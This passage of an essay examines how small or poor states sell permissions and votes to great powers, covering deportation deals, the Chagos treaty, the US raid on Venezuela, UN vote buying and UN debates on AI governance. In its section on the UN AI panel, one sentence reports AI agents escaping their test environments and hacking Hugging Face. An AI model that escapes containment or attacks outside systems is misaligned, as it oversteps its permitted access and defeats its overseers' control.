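Nauru's price is so much higher because Australia had few alternatives. Its High Court had ruled in 2023 that the government could not detain people indefinitely when it had no real prospect of deporting them. Hardly any other country would take them, so without a deal they would have gone on living in Australia. The United States could ask dozens of governments and threaten them as well. Ghana accepted deportees from other West African countries and said it took no payment. Washington lifted visa restrictions on Ghanaians soon afterwards. A state in that position consents partly in return for relief from a penalty, which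 Lesotho may also have hoped for when it licensed Starlink.

Competition also seems to have brought the price down. Britain paid Rwanda £290 million between 2022 and 2024 under a plan to send asylum seekers there. Only four people went, all volunteers, before a new British government cancelled the plan. Rwanda later agreed to take people from the United States for about one fiftieth of that sum, though this agreement covered far fewer people than the British plan.

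Full automation might increase the demand for this service. Rich countries now put up with some unwanted migration partly because they need the workers, and automation would remove that reason. But more poor governments would also be short of money and willing to provide the service.

### How easily can another state offer the same thing?

Ship flags are the easiest of the four to copy. A new registry needs a law and a contractor, so the fee is tiny. Liberia stays ahead of newcomers because of its reputation with port inspectors, which takes years to build, but Panama and the Marshall Islands have good reputations too.

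Accepting deportees is nearly as easy legally but harder politically. Many governments won't do it because they have to answer to their own voters and courts. The price is therefore low for a buyer that can pressure many countries and high for one with only one willing neighbour.

Charter cities are harder to imitate because few states will let an investor write civil law and choose the judges, although thousands of special economic zones already offer low taxes. Honduras still has competition. Saint Kitts and Nevis passed a law for privately developed zones in 2025, and some of the same promoters want "freedom cities" inside the United States. Because Honduras has already repealed its charter city law once, it would now have to offer investors better terms than a state that has never done so.

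Anguilla, with 16,000 people, earned several times as much from .ai domains in 2025 as Liberia does from registering the world's largest fleet of ships, because no other government can sell .ai. But customers can choose from hundreds of other domain endings, and they pay Anguilla's price only because .ai suggests artificial intelligence to other people.

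## Diego Garcia and Venezuela: law and force over territory

A state can charge for permission only if others think they need it. Britain and the United States have run a military base on Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, for half a century without the consent of Mauritius, which claims the island. Mauritius has used UN votes and courts to win a treaty worth an average of £101 million a year, but Britain has not ratified it. In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, which left the United States in charge of selling the country's oil. Venezuela is being paid for the oil, but the United States controls the account.

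### Why Diego Garcia is hard to replace

Diego Garcia is the largest of the Chagos Islands, which Britain governs as the British Indian Ocean Territory. The .io internet domain belongs to the territory. Long-range bombers stationed at the military base on Diego Garcia can reach the Middle East, South Asia and East Africa. The United States calls the base "an all but indispensable platform", according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). About 2,500 people work there, most of them American, and the base has supported American wars from Vietnam to Afghanistan.

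Diego Garcia's remoteness protects it. Iran fired missiles at the island from about 4,000 kilometres away in March 2026 and failed to hit it, but Iranian attacks damaged American bases in the Gulf. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) suggests that such losses, and doubts about whether host countries will allow access, could make Washington rely more on remote islands.

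The United States still needs Britain's permission to use Diego Garcia for military operations. Britain at first refused to let American bombers use the island against Iran, then allowed only "specific and limited defensive operations". Because the sovereign may be able to block some wartime operations from the island, sovereignty over it is worth more than the price of the land.

### How Britain separated the islands

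Britain governed the Chagos Islands as part of its colony of Mauritius until 1965. In 1964 the United States said it was interested in building on Diego Garcia, and Britain began talks with the colony's premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam. He wanted to lease the islands, but British ministers privately agreed to detach them by force if he refused to give them up, according to the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019).

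On 23 September 1965 Ramgoolam accepted detachment of the islands in principle. His outside option was to lose them anyway. Britain offered up to £3 million, perhaps £70 million in today's money, and promised to return the islands when it no longer needed them for defence. It also agreed that Mauritius would get the benefit of any oil or minerals found there. The next day Britain announced that it favoured independence for Mauritius.

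Between 1967 and 1973 Britain removed the islands' inhabitants, as many as 2,000 people, or stopped them from returning. It paid Mauritius £650,000 in 1972 to help resettle them. In 1982 it paid another £4 million and required the islanders in Mauritius to sign away their claims.

### From an advisory opinion to a treaty

One state can sue another at the International Court of Justice only if both accept the court's jurisdiction, and Britain did not accept it for its dispute with Mauritius. But the UN General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion on any legal question. In June 2017 the Assembly voted 94 to 15 to do so, at Mauritius's urging. Some states objected that the request bypassed the need for British consent. The court answered that the Assembly wanted help with decolonisation, which is part of its own work.

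In February 2019 the International Court of Justice concluded that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. The court reasoned that Mauritius was still a colony when its leaders agreed to the islands' detachment, so the agreement did not express the free will of its people. Three months later the General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 116 votes to 6, with 56 abstentions.

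Neither the opinion nor the vote was binding, but other bodies acted on them. In 2021 a chamber of the Law of the Sea Tribunal treated Mauritius as sovereign when it agreed to hear a dispute over the sea boundary with the Maldives, and the Universal Postal Union stopped accepting the British territory's stamps. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Agreement concerning the Chagos Archipelago including Diego Garcia*, British officials feared that Mauritius would eventually win a binding judgment, which would make it harder to get overflight clearances, secure communications and contractors for the base. Britain spent 2021 and 2022 trying to persuade Mauritius to drop its campaign, then opened negotiations.

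The government that wrote this memorandum was trying to persuade Parliament to support the treaty, so it had reason to stress the danger. But the previous government, led by the party that now opposes the treaty, held eleven of the thirteen rounds of talks.

### What the treaty would give each side

Britain and Mauritius signed the treaty on 22 May 2025. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement concerning the Chagos Archipelago including Diego Garcia* (2025), Mauritius is sovereign over all the islands, and Britain may exercise Mauritius's rights on Diego Garcia for 99 years. The two governments can agree to extend this by 40 years. If they don't, Britain may still match any other party's offer to use the island during those 40 years.

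| Payment from Britain | Amount |
|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | £165 million a year |
| Years 4 to 13 | £120 million a year |
| Years 14 to 99 | £120 million a year, rising with inflation |
| Development projects, for 25 years from year 4 | £45 million a year |
| Trust fund for Chagossians, year 2 | £40 million |

The British government puts the total cost at £3.4 billion and its opponents at £35 billion. Both figures can be right. The £35 billion is roughly the sum of all the cash payments if inflation runs a little above 2 percent a year. In today's prices the payments come to about £10 billion, and the government reaches £3.4 billion by counting later payments as worth less than earlier ones. For Mauritius, the first year's £165 million would be about 1.4 percent of national income. The United States agreed in 2014 to pay Djibouti, a much poorer country than Mauritius, about $63 million a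 year for its base there.

In return, Mauritius gives up nearly all the power a landlord would normally have. Britain controls who and what enters Diego Garcia. It must inform Mauritius of an attack on another country launched from the base, but it does not need permission. Mauritius can end the treaty only if Britain fails to pay, if Britain attacks or threatens Mauritius, or if someone attacks Mauritius from the base. Mauritius keeps sovereignty over fish and other natural resources around Diego Garcia but can exercise it only by joint decision with Britain. The treaty prevents an obsolescing bargain because Mauritius cannot raise its price for 99 years.

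### Objections from Chagossians and British critics

Many Chagossians object that two governments bargained over their home without giving them a meaningful say. The treaty lets Mauritius resettle people on the other islands, but not on Diego Garcia, where the largest community lived. Mauritius would run the £40 million trust fund, and critics quoted in Hansard's *Chagos Archipelago Sovereignty* said that Chagossians in Britain were not guaranteed any of the money. Other Chagossians support the treaty because they see it as the only realistic way back. By April 2026 the British territory's court had ruled that the ban on Chagossians living in the islands was unlawful, and the territory was appealing. In practice, governments sell the resources over which Resolution 1803 gives sovereignty to "peoples and nations".

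British critics deny that Britain had to give up the islands. A Conservative motion in Hansard's *British Indian Ocean Territory* (2025) called the deal "a policy choice, not a legal necessity", since the court's opinion was only advisory. Policy Exchange, a British think tank, argues in *Why the UK should not cede the Chagos Islands to Mauritius* that the treaty's safeguards would be hard to enforce, that the treaty creates legal risks of its own, and that Mauritius might work with Britain's adversaries. Opponents also ask whether a treaty banning nuclear weapons from Africa, which binds Mauritius, would then cover the base.

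The critics have a good case that no court could have forced Britain out. Their response is weaker on the slower harm that officials described, such as trouble getting contractors and overflight clearances. Both sides are guessing how serious that harm would have become.

### Washington changes its mind

The United States welcomed the treaty in 2025. In January 2026, while arguing with European leaders over his wish to take Greenland, President Trump called the handover "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". Britain then refused to join the war on Iran, and Anadolu Agency's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026) reports that Trump withdrew his support because of that refusal.

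Trump's objection was enough to stop the treaty because Britain must update its 1966 agreement with the United States on the base before ratifying. Officials had finished a new text by April 2026, but the politicians could not sign it, according to the foreign office minister's statement in Hansard's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026). Parliament then ran out of time to pass the bill implementing the treaty. In September Trump called the treaty a "terrible deal" when he met the new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

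In November Burnham said he wanted to "recast the arrangement" and suggested an American agreement with Denmark over Greenland as a possible model. Mauritius obtained a promise of a joint roadmap by the end of December and is considering legal action if nothing comes of it, according to Le Mauricien's *Chagos : un ultimatum diplomatique avant fin décembre* (2026). It also insists on taking part in any talks about the base.

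The Maritime Executive's *Chagos Climb Down Calls for a New Plan* pointed out that the base operates as before and nobody pays rent. Without a deal, Britain keeps what it has, along with the legal risk, while Mauritius gets nothing, though it had been counting on the money to reduce its debt. The Institute for Security Studies argues that Mauritius lost its leverage by promising early on that the American base could stay. Mauritius may have another chance to bargain when the 1966 agreement expires in 2036, but it has never had possession of Diego Garcia, so it can't order anyone to leave.

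### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter allows force if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. A government can also invite foreign troops in. Before the twentieth century a state could gain lawful title to territory by conquest, as Chile did with the nitrate provinces it took from Peru and Bolivia. Today other states are supposed not to recognise such gains.

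The ban on the use of force has no reliable enforcer, because each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any action against itself. How well the ban protects a poor state with valuable territory depends on whether a great power faces other consequences for breaking it.

### The operation in Venezuela

Venezuela has the world's largest proven oil reserves, about 300 billion barrels. In December 2025 the United States began blockading US-sanctioned tankers carrying Venezuelan oil. Before dawn on 3 January 2026, American special forces supported by more than 150 aircraft raided Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife. The United States flew them to New York, where both pleaded not guilty to drug charges. No Americans died in the raid, but Venezuela put the death toll at about 100. Cuba said 32 of the dead were Cuban military and security officers.

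Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela, but American troops did not stay to occupy it. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and kept most of the government in place. She cooperated under threat of another American attack, while the US Navy still controlled the sea routes.

The American ambassador told the Security Council that this was a law-enforcement operation against two indicted fugitives, and that the United States was neither at war with Venezuela nor occupying it. Washington had not recognised Maduro as president since 2019, and many other governments also thought he had stolen the 2024 election. But an arrest warrant gives police no right to enter another country without its consent, and a ruler's illegitimacy does not remove his country's protection under the UN Charter. Few international lawyers would call drug smuggling an armed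 attack. The US Justice Department concluded that the president had authority under American law and left the question of international law open.

Russia, China, Brazil, Mexico and Colombia condemned the raid, and the UN secretary-general called it a dangerous precedent. Argentina's president celebrated the raid. Most European governments called for respect for international law without directly accusing the United States of breaking it. The Security Council met but took no action, and no major power imposed sanctions.

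### Who controls the oil money

Within days of the raid, Trump said Venezuela would hand over 30 to 50 million barrels of oil for the United States to sell at market prices. Trading companies handled the first sales. An executive order of 9 January described the proceeds as Venezuelan property in American custody and barred Venezuela's creditors from seizing them. The order left Venezuela with legal title but gave Washington control of the cash. *Venezuela's Oil Exports to the US Hit a Seven-Year High* (Fernández, 2026) reported that by August the export revenue was going into an account at the US Treasury.

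Venezuela's government says it received $15 billion from oil sales between January and November and is spending it on salaries and public services, according to Brasil de Fato's *Governo venezuelano confirma ingresso de US$ 15 bilhões da venda de petróleo* (2026). That is about $43 per barrel pumped, while Brent crude, the world benchmark, was selling for close to $90. Venezuela uses some of its oil at home, sells its heavy crude at a discount and gives foreign partners a share, so the gap does not prove that anyone took the difference. Outsiders have had little to check the accounts against. In November the New York Times revealed a confidential report by the accounting firm KPMG on how Washington had managed the money, according to Jorquera's *Las noticias de economía del 11Nov en Venezuela* (2026).

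The United States seems to have taken control of Venezuela's oil revenue more than the revenue itself. That control still has political value, because Washington can now decide who gets the oil. China had been Venezuela's main customer, and Cuba had depended on Venezuelan oil.

### Did seizure raise the value of the oil?

Venezuela pumped more than 3 million barrels of oil a day in the late 1990s and roughly 1 million in late 2025. In October 2026 it pumped about 1.16 million, according to OPEC figures in *Who Can Pump Venezuela's Oil Now?* (Mann 2026). Whether that is an increase depends on whose count is used for 2025.

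The destination of Venezuela's oil has changed much more. Shipments to the United States reached 786,000 barrels a day in July, a seven-year high, and by December Venezuela had been America's second-largest foreign supplier for six months, according to La Verdad's *Venezuela suma 6 meses como segundo proveedor petrolero de EE. UU* (2026). But American refiners still buy Venezuelan oil only when the price suits them. In November, high shipping costs cut the flow to 274,000 barrels a day, the lowest of the year, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Espinoza's *Exportaciones petroleras venezolanas a EEUU rebotan y alcanzan su tercera mejor semana* (2026). The same article reports that shipments then rose to 734,000 barrels a day in the week to 20 November.

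Oil companies have been quicker to sign agreements with Venezuela than to drill there. In January the country changed its oil law to let private firms run fields and take disputes to arbitration. By November its acting president said it had signed 84 oil and gas agreements, but output was still near 1.2 million barrels a day (Silva Santos, *Venezuela Says It Has Signed 84 Oil Deals*, 2026). NABEP, an American-backed operator, pumps about 230,000 barrels a day, a fifth of the total, and expects to pass 250,000 by the end of the year (The Rio Times, *Venezuela Oil Operator Eyes 250,000 Barrels*, 2026).

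A week after the raid that removed Venezuela's hostile president in a night, ExxonMobil's chief executive told Trump that the country was "uninvestable" without large legal changes. The consultancy Rystad Energy estimated that restoring output to 3 million barrels a day would cost about $183 billion and take until 2040. Over that period, investors have to consider whether a later Venezuelan government will honour contracts signed under American pressure, and force could not assure them that it would.

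If the raid did add 200,000 barrels of oil a day, they would sell for about $4.4 billion a year at $60 a barrel, before production costs. Keeping one aircraft-carrier group at sea costs roughly $2 billion to $3 billion a year. The operation looks like a poor way to make money so far, though eleven months is a short time in the oil business.

### Niger expels a base

The United States withdrew its troops from Niger when the government told it to. It had about 1,000 troops there and had spent around $110 million on a drone base at Agadez, in the north. Army officers seized power in July 2023 and made the French garrison leave that December. In March 2024, after American officials had warned the new government about its dealings with Russia and Iran, it cancelled its military agreement with the United States. The last American troops left in September.

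Niger regained the airfield and its freedom to choose partners. Russian instructors arrived before the Americans had left. Niger lost American surveillance, training and much of its American aid, although the United States had already suspended much of this after the coup. Islamist groups have continued to kill many soldiers and villagers. The violence was already bad when the Americans were there, so it is hard to say how much worse their departure made it.

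The American investment at Agadez gave Niger little to bargain with, because $110 million is a small sum to the Pentagon and drones can fly from other countries, so the United States left. Niger's possession of the land mattered more than any legal argument. Mauritius has a legal claim to Diego Garcia but does not control it. Possession did not protect Venezuela, and it protected Niger only because Washington did not think the base was worth fighting for.

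### What still deters seizure, and how much of it depends on people

Occupation has been the largest burden in taking a country's resources. The United States had up to 170,000 troops in Iraq after 2003, and about 4,500 Americans died there. Full automation would remove most of this burden if machines could patrol, guard and repair. Voters who turn against a war because their soldiers are dying might tolerate one fought by robots. After the raid on Caracas, the United States avoided occupation in a different way, by leaving the local government in office and controlling its exports. This approach needs few soldiers even without full automation, but it works only while the local rulers obey.

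Workers can also make a seized asset worthless by refusing to run it. Staff at Venezuela's state oil company went on strike in December 2002 and cut output by more than two thirds within weeks. Full automation would remove this defence, the one that poor countries with large extractive industries could most easily have used.

Sabotage needs far fewer people. Insurgents attacked Iraqi pipelines hundreds of times, and the country's oil output took about five years to rise clearly above its pre-war level. Cheap drones make long pipelines and power lines easier to hit. Automation would help both attackers and guards, but the AI-owning power would presumably have better machines and more of them. Sabotage would therefore probably protect a poor state less than it does now, though it would still offer some protection. Iran damaged American bases and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which shows how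 much a weaker state can do with missiles, but it spent decades and a great deal of money preparing.

A rival great power can deter seizure without workers or soldiers on the ground, since its strongest threats are nuclear, economic and increasingly automated. But it has to care enough to do so, and although Russia and China had supplied Maduro with weapons and loans, neither tried to defend him. If one country gained a long lead in AI, its rivals might be unable to help even if they wanted to.

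The reputational damage from seizing territory or resources doesn't depend on human labor either. Other governments will be slower to offer the seizing state bases, markets and minerals, and companies will hesitate to invest where ownership is in doubt. That gives the United States a reason to say that the oil money still belongs to Venezuela. The deterrent lasts as long as the state needs willing partners, and a state whose AI-run machines can make most things at home would need fewer.

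Cheaper seizure would hurt the owners of the best assets most. Suppose again that a site is worth 100 to a buyer. If the next best site is worth 80, splitting the gain of 20 equally gives the state a price of 10, and the threat of seizure lowers that price only if seizure costs less than 20. If the next best site is worth only 40, the state can normally get 30, but a seizure cost of 20 would raise the buyer's outside option to 80 and cut the price to 10.

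## Votes in international bodies

Every state has votes to sell, even a landlocked one without minerals, and casting them takes little labor beyond a few diplomats. Other governments can pay for a vote or punish the state that casts it, but they can't seize it the way the United States took control of Venezuela's oil sales. The value of a vote depends on how much it counts, which varies greatly between international bodies.

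### Equal votes, weighted votes and vetoes

| Body | Who votes | What a decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 members, one vote each | A majority of those voting for or against, or two thirds on important questions |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | All members, one vote each | A majority, though its conferences nearly always settle matters by consensus |
| Council of the International Seabed Authority | 36 elected members, one vote each | Usually two thirds, with no majority against in any of its interest groups |
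| IMF and World Bank | All members, mostly in proportion to their financial shares | A majority of votes for loans, 85 percent for the largest changes |
| UN Security Council | Five permanent and ten temporary members, one vote each | Nine votes in favour and no permanent member against |

The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes in the IMF, enough to block any change that needs 85 percent. Tuvalu has about 0.03 percent. In the General Assembly each has one vote, but a state loses its vote once it owes two full years of contributions. In February 2026, Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough to get back under that limit, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

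A vote is worth buying only if it might change the result. In the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members, one vote rarely does, and on the Security Council the veto leaves temporary members with little power. If the Council's fifteen members declare their support for a resolution one at a time, in random order, a temporary member's vote is decisive only when all five permanent members and exactly three temporary ones have declared before it. This happens in less than 0.2 percent of orderings, while each permanent member is decisive in 19.6 percent. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker 2006) cites this calculation as a reason to doubt that anyone would bribe a temporary member.

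Two things make those votes more valuable than the calculation implies. Permanent members often abstain, and if two of them do, a resolution needs six of the ten temporary members. Governments also want more than the minimum. Unanimous Council resolutions raise American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points, according to research cited by Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*

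### What a Security Council seat earns

Kuziemko and Werker compared American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001 in the years when a country sat on the UN Security Council and the years when it did not. American aid was 59 percent higher during a term, an increase of about $16 million a year for a typical developing country. Aid from UN agencies was 8 percent higher.

Vote buying is one explanation for why poor countries receive more aid while they hold a seat on the UN Security Council. Another is that a seat lets a poor country draw attention to its needs. A third is that a country becoming more active in the world might win both a seat and more aid. Membership is not random, since regional groups nominate candidates, two thirds of the General Assembly must approve them, and some governments campaign hard.

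The timing of the aid counts against both alternatives. Aid jumped in the year of a country's election, stayed high for the two-year term and fell back almost immediately after it. Members have to leave then because the rules forbid consecutive terms, and a need that donors had just noticed would not disappear on that schedule. The increase was also larger in years of major diplomatic crises, which candidates could hardly have predicted. It reached 166 percent in the busiest years, according to Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes*. The extra UN money came mainly through UNICEF, where the United States has long had great influence.

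This is good evidence that the seat itself brings in aid. It does not establish that any government changed its vote, because the United States might have been paying for general goodwill or rewarding governments that already agreed with it.

Dreher and colleagues collected all 36,550 votes that Security Council members cast on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. Temporary members received more American aid and larger IMF and World Bank loans when they voted with the United States, but not when they voted against it. The United States tended to reward friendly countries directly and less friendly ones through the IMF and World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice. When Tanzania joined the Council in 1975, its American aid rose from $38 million to $116 million. American aid to Bangladesh fell during its term, but its IMF loans rose from nothing in 1978 to $85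 million in 1979 and $400 million in 1980.

But governments choose how to vote, so this design brings back a problem that Kuziemko and Werker had partly avoided. A government that moves towards Washington for its own reasons may both vote with it and get more aid. The sample is also small. Only five countries join the Council each year, some of them rich, and a few large aid recipients can move the average. The best reply to these objections is that studies of different lenders have found similar results. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, in *Global horse trading*, used data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that temporary Council members were more likely to have IMF programmes, and that those programmes came with fewer conditions. *Trading Favors?* (2020) cites a similar result for the number of World Bank projects.

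The lending results link the IMF and the World Bank, where voting power follows financial contributions, to the Security Council, where a veto can block a resolution. The United States can use its weight in the two lenders to reward a vote in the Council, largely with other members' money.

A state that refuses to vote as a donor wants can lose aid. Yemen lost American aid after it voted against the 1990 resolution that authorised force against Iraq. China could have vetoed the resolution but abstained. A member of Congress complained that the administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately after the vote.

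A Council seat is still a small asset because it comes so rarely. Africa's 54 states share three seats, so the average state serves two years in every 36. At $16 million for each year served, a seat is worth less than $1 million a year averaged over the 36 years, or perhaps twice that at today's prices. By comparison, Kiribati earned $132 million from tuna in 2024.

It is also unclear how much the population gains. Vreeland and Dreher treat the seat as a useful commodity for a poor country's government, and ask separately whether the money helps the country. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in 2010 that temporary members' economies grew more slowly than those of other countries and that their governments became less democratic, though how members are selected could also have affected that result.

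### Japan and the Whaling Commission

The International Whaling Commission gives each member one vote, and any state may join, including landlocked Mongolia. In 1982 it voted by the required three-quarters majority to ban commercial whaling. Japan wanted to lift the ban and encouraged small, poor states to join. In 2001 an official of Japan's fisheries agency told Australian radio that promises of aid were one of the tools Japan had to use.

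Statistical studies by Miller and Dolšak in 2007 and by Strand and Tuman in 2012 linked Japanese aid to votes for Japan's side. This evidence is weaker than that from the Security Council. Members don't leave on a fixed date, so there is no sudden change to test, and Japan had other reasons to help many of the same countries, such as access to their fishing grounds. The official's remark makes vote buying more believable than the statistics alone would.

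In 2006 Japan and its allies in the International Whaling Commission won a vote, by 33 to 32, to declare that the ban on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because lifting the ban required a three-quarters majority. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. If Japan had been buying votes, it gained much less from them than from leaving.

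### Threats after the aid cuts

All these studies use data from 2015 or earlier. In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency and cancelled most of the agency's programmes, so the reward for a helpful vote has probably shrunk. Threats cost less than aid, and the United States has made them in both of President Trump's terms.

In December 2017 Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that opposed his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The General Assembly voted against him by 128 to 9. Four of the nine were small Pacific states, including Nauru.

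A threat seems to have worked better in October 2025, when members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, met to adopt a charge on emissions from ships. The United States warned supporters that they could face visa restrictions, port fees and limits on ships flying their flags. Members had approved the plan by 63 to 16 that April, but they now voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Oil exporters also lobbied against the charge, so American pressure was not the only cause. The case suggests that a powerful state will work harder to win a vote on a decision that would bind its companies than on a non-binding one like the Jerusalem resolution.

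### Selling recognition

A state also decides for itself which governments to recognise. China refuses diplomatic relations with any country that recognises Taiwan, and both governments have paid for recognition. In July 2002 Nauru switched from Taiwan to China for a reported $137 million in aid and debt relief, more than $10,000 per resident. It went back to Taiwan in 2005 and switched to China again in January 2024. Before the last switch it had reportedly asked Taiwan for about $83 million to cover a budget shortfall.

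Diplomatic recognition can sell for far more than most votes because China and Taiwan compete for it, and each is worse off if the other wins. The seller can also threaten to switch sides later, which gives the buyer a reason to keep paying, though only about a dozen states still have recognition to withdraw from Taiwan. Paraguay is one of them, and Taiwan's contribution to a data centre there is probably such a payment. Recognition requires no workers, so a country could keep selling it under full automation, but only while the dispute between China and Taiwan lasts.

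### How the UN has voted on AI

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, an American proposal, without a vote in March 2024. On 26 August 2025 it adopted another resolution without a vote, according to a voting list from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025). This one created a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess AI's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The Group of 77, which negotiates for more than 130 developing countries, said it had been flexible in the talks but still wanted help to build its members' own AI capacity, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

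By February 2026 the United States had turned against the panel. It demanded a recorded vote on the members and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Paraguay's government had just offered cheap electricity to AI companies and was on good terms with Washington, but there is no evidence that it traded its vote.

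The panel published a preliminary report in July, warning that current safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations. The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In their September summary, the chairs noted broad agreement that developing countries need their own computing power, data and skills as well as access to AI developed by others. Governments still disagreed about what AI governance should cover and which institutions should be responsible for it.

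The panel has also examined particular companies. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that in September the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Such scrutiny may embarrass a company, but the panel cannot order it to do anything.

American officials have kept rejecting global rules. In June an under secretary of state urged countries to pursue partnerships among free-market economies instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from advanced AI, and the White House science adviser warned there that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States did make a narrow deal on AI incidents directly with China,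 the country whose capabilities are closest to its own, but most other countries got only a forum for discussion.

At the same General Assembly session, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Developing countries asked for more than restraint. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reported that Pakistan supported slowing the most advanced AI but warned against using a slowdown to keep others out.

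### A bloc that often splits

If the members of the Group of 77 negotiated and voted as a bloc, they would have the two thirds needed for any decision of the General Assembly. They came close to voting together on 25 November 2026, when the Assembly's economic committee, in which every member has a vote, approved a text on trade and development by 134 to 3. But the committee divided sharply that day over a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

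The last column of the table gives the smallest number of supporters that would have had to switch sides to defeat each text. A tie counts as a defeat.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Switches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the AI panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 58 |
| Trade and development, November 2026 | 134 | 3 | 47 | 66 |
| Russian draft on AI, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 11 |

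Any donor would find it hard to win over 58 governments, but winning over eleven might be feasible if the text mattered enough. The Russian draft probably didn't matter enough. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI, and even governments that supported that role objected to the draft. The European Union said the draft tried to influence a separate UN review before governments had discussed it, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to procedure.

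More than 50 members of the Group of 77 did not vote for the draft. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poor countries to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue, which will meet in New York in May 2027. Delegates settle most of the wording before the vote, so a government that can't pay for specialists and travel has much less say over the text, even though its vote is equal. The ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the dialogue's two chairs, so a very small state will at least help set the agenda. The chairs have to find "common understandings" among governments, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

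### Can a majority bind an AI-owning power?

A majority vote cannot bind an AI-owning power that opposes it. General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations. President Erdoğan of Türkiye has called for a UN convention on AI, but it would bind only the states that ratified it. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, can each veto its decisions.

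Tax negotiations show what is likely to happen if the majority goes ahead anyway. African states led a campaign for a UN tax convention, which would give developing countries more say over how governments tax multinational companies. In 2024 the economic committee approved their text with 125 votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. The United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025. The other states can still write a treaty, but it would not bind the United States, where most of the largest technology companies are based.

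A majority also needs money to run what it creates. The Assembly sets the UN's budget and each member's share, and these decisions are binding. The United States is responsible for 22 percent of the regular budget, the largest share of any country, and by early 2026 it was far behind on its payments. It could in theory lose its Assembly vote for this, but that might not matter much to a government that expects to be outvoted there most of the time.

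The majority in the UN General Assembly can withhold its approval, which sometimes matters. Assembly votes helped Mauritius secure a treaty with Britain over the Chagos Islands, though American opposition then stalled it. Democratic governments probably care more about approval than companies or autocracies do. Nobody has measured what UN approval of an AI programme would be worth to any of them.

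Technical standards give the majority a little more influence. The ITU's standards are voluntary, but many poor countries copy them into national rules, so companies that want to sell there have a reason to follow them. That reason weakens if full automation leaves people there with little to spend. The owner of the best AI could also set a standard in practice by refusing to support any other.

Decisions about radio spectrum come closest to binding a powerful state against its will. The ITU's radio conferences amend a treaty that the United States has joined and that satellite companies rely on for protection. The next conference, in Shanghai in 2027, is due to consider limits on satellite terminals that operate in a country without its permission. A strict rule would strengthen the position of governments that have refused to license Starlink. But the ITU could not enforce the rule, as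 Iran's complaint about Starlink showed, and governments can enter reservations to decisions they dislike.

Poor states might get more from a majority by using it to bind themselves to refuse data-centre sites, minerals and licences to companies that broke common rules on AI, much as the Law of the Sea Convention forbids its members to recognise mining rights acquired outside the Seabed Authority. Even if the United States stayed out, its companies would still face the refusals. For this to work, the members would need something the companies wanted and could not easily get from a country outside the agreement, and they would have to resist separate offers. The eight tuna states manage to resist such offers partly because they can use satellites to count the days each boat fishes. A refusal by a hundred governments would be much harder to check, and the first few to break it could probably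 charge the most.

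## What land and resources would earn under full automation

A joint refusal by poor states would hurt AI companies only if an automated economy needed what those states control. Economists who have modelled such an economy disagree widely about how much land, energy and minerals would earn in it. The owners of natural resources end up with nearly all the world's income in some models and almost none in others, mostly because the models make different assumptions about what machines can replace.

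### How a better technique can make an exporter poorer

A resource-saving innovation is a new technique that lowers demand for natural resources at given prices. Synthetic nitrogen lowered demand for Chilean nitrate, and AI could lower demand for many materials at once by designing lighter parts and less wasteful factories. Korinek and Stiglitz used a small model to work out when such a technique hurts the country that exports the resource.

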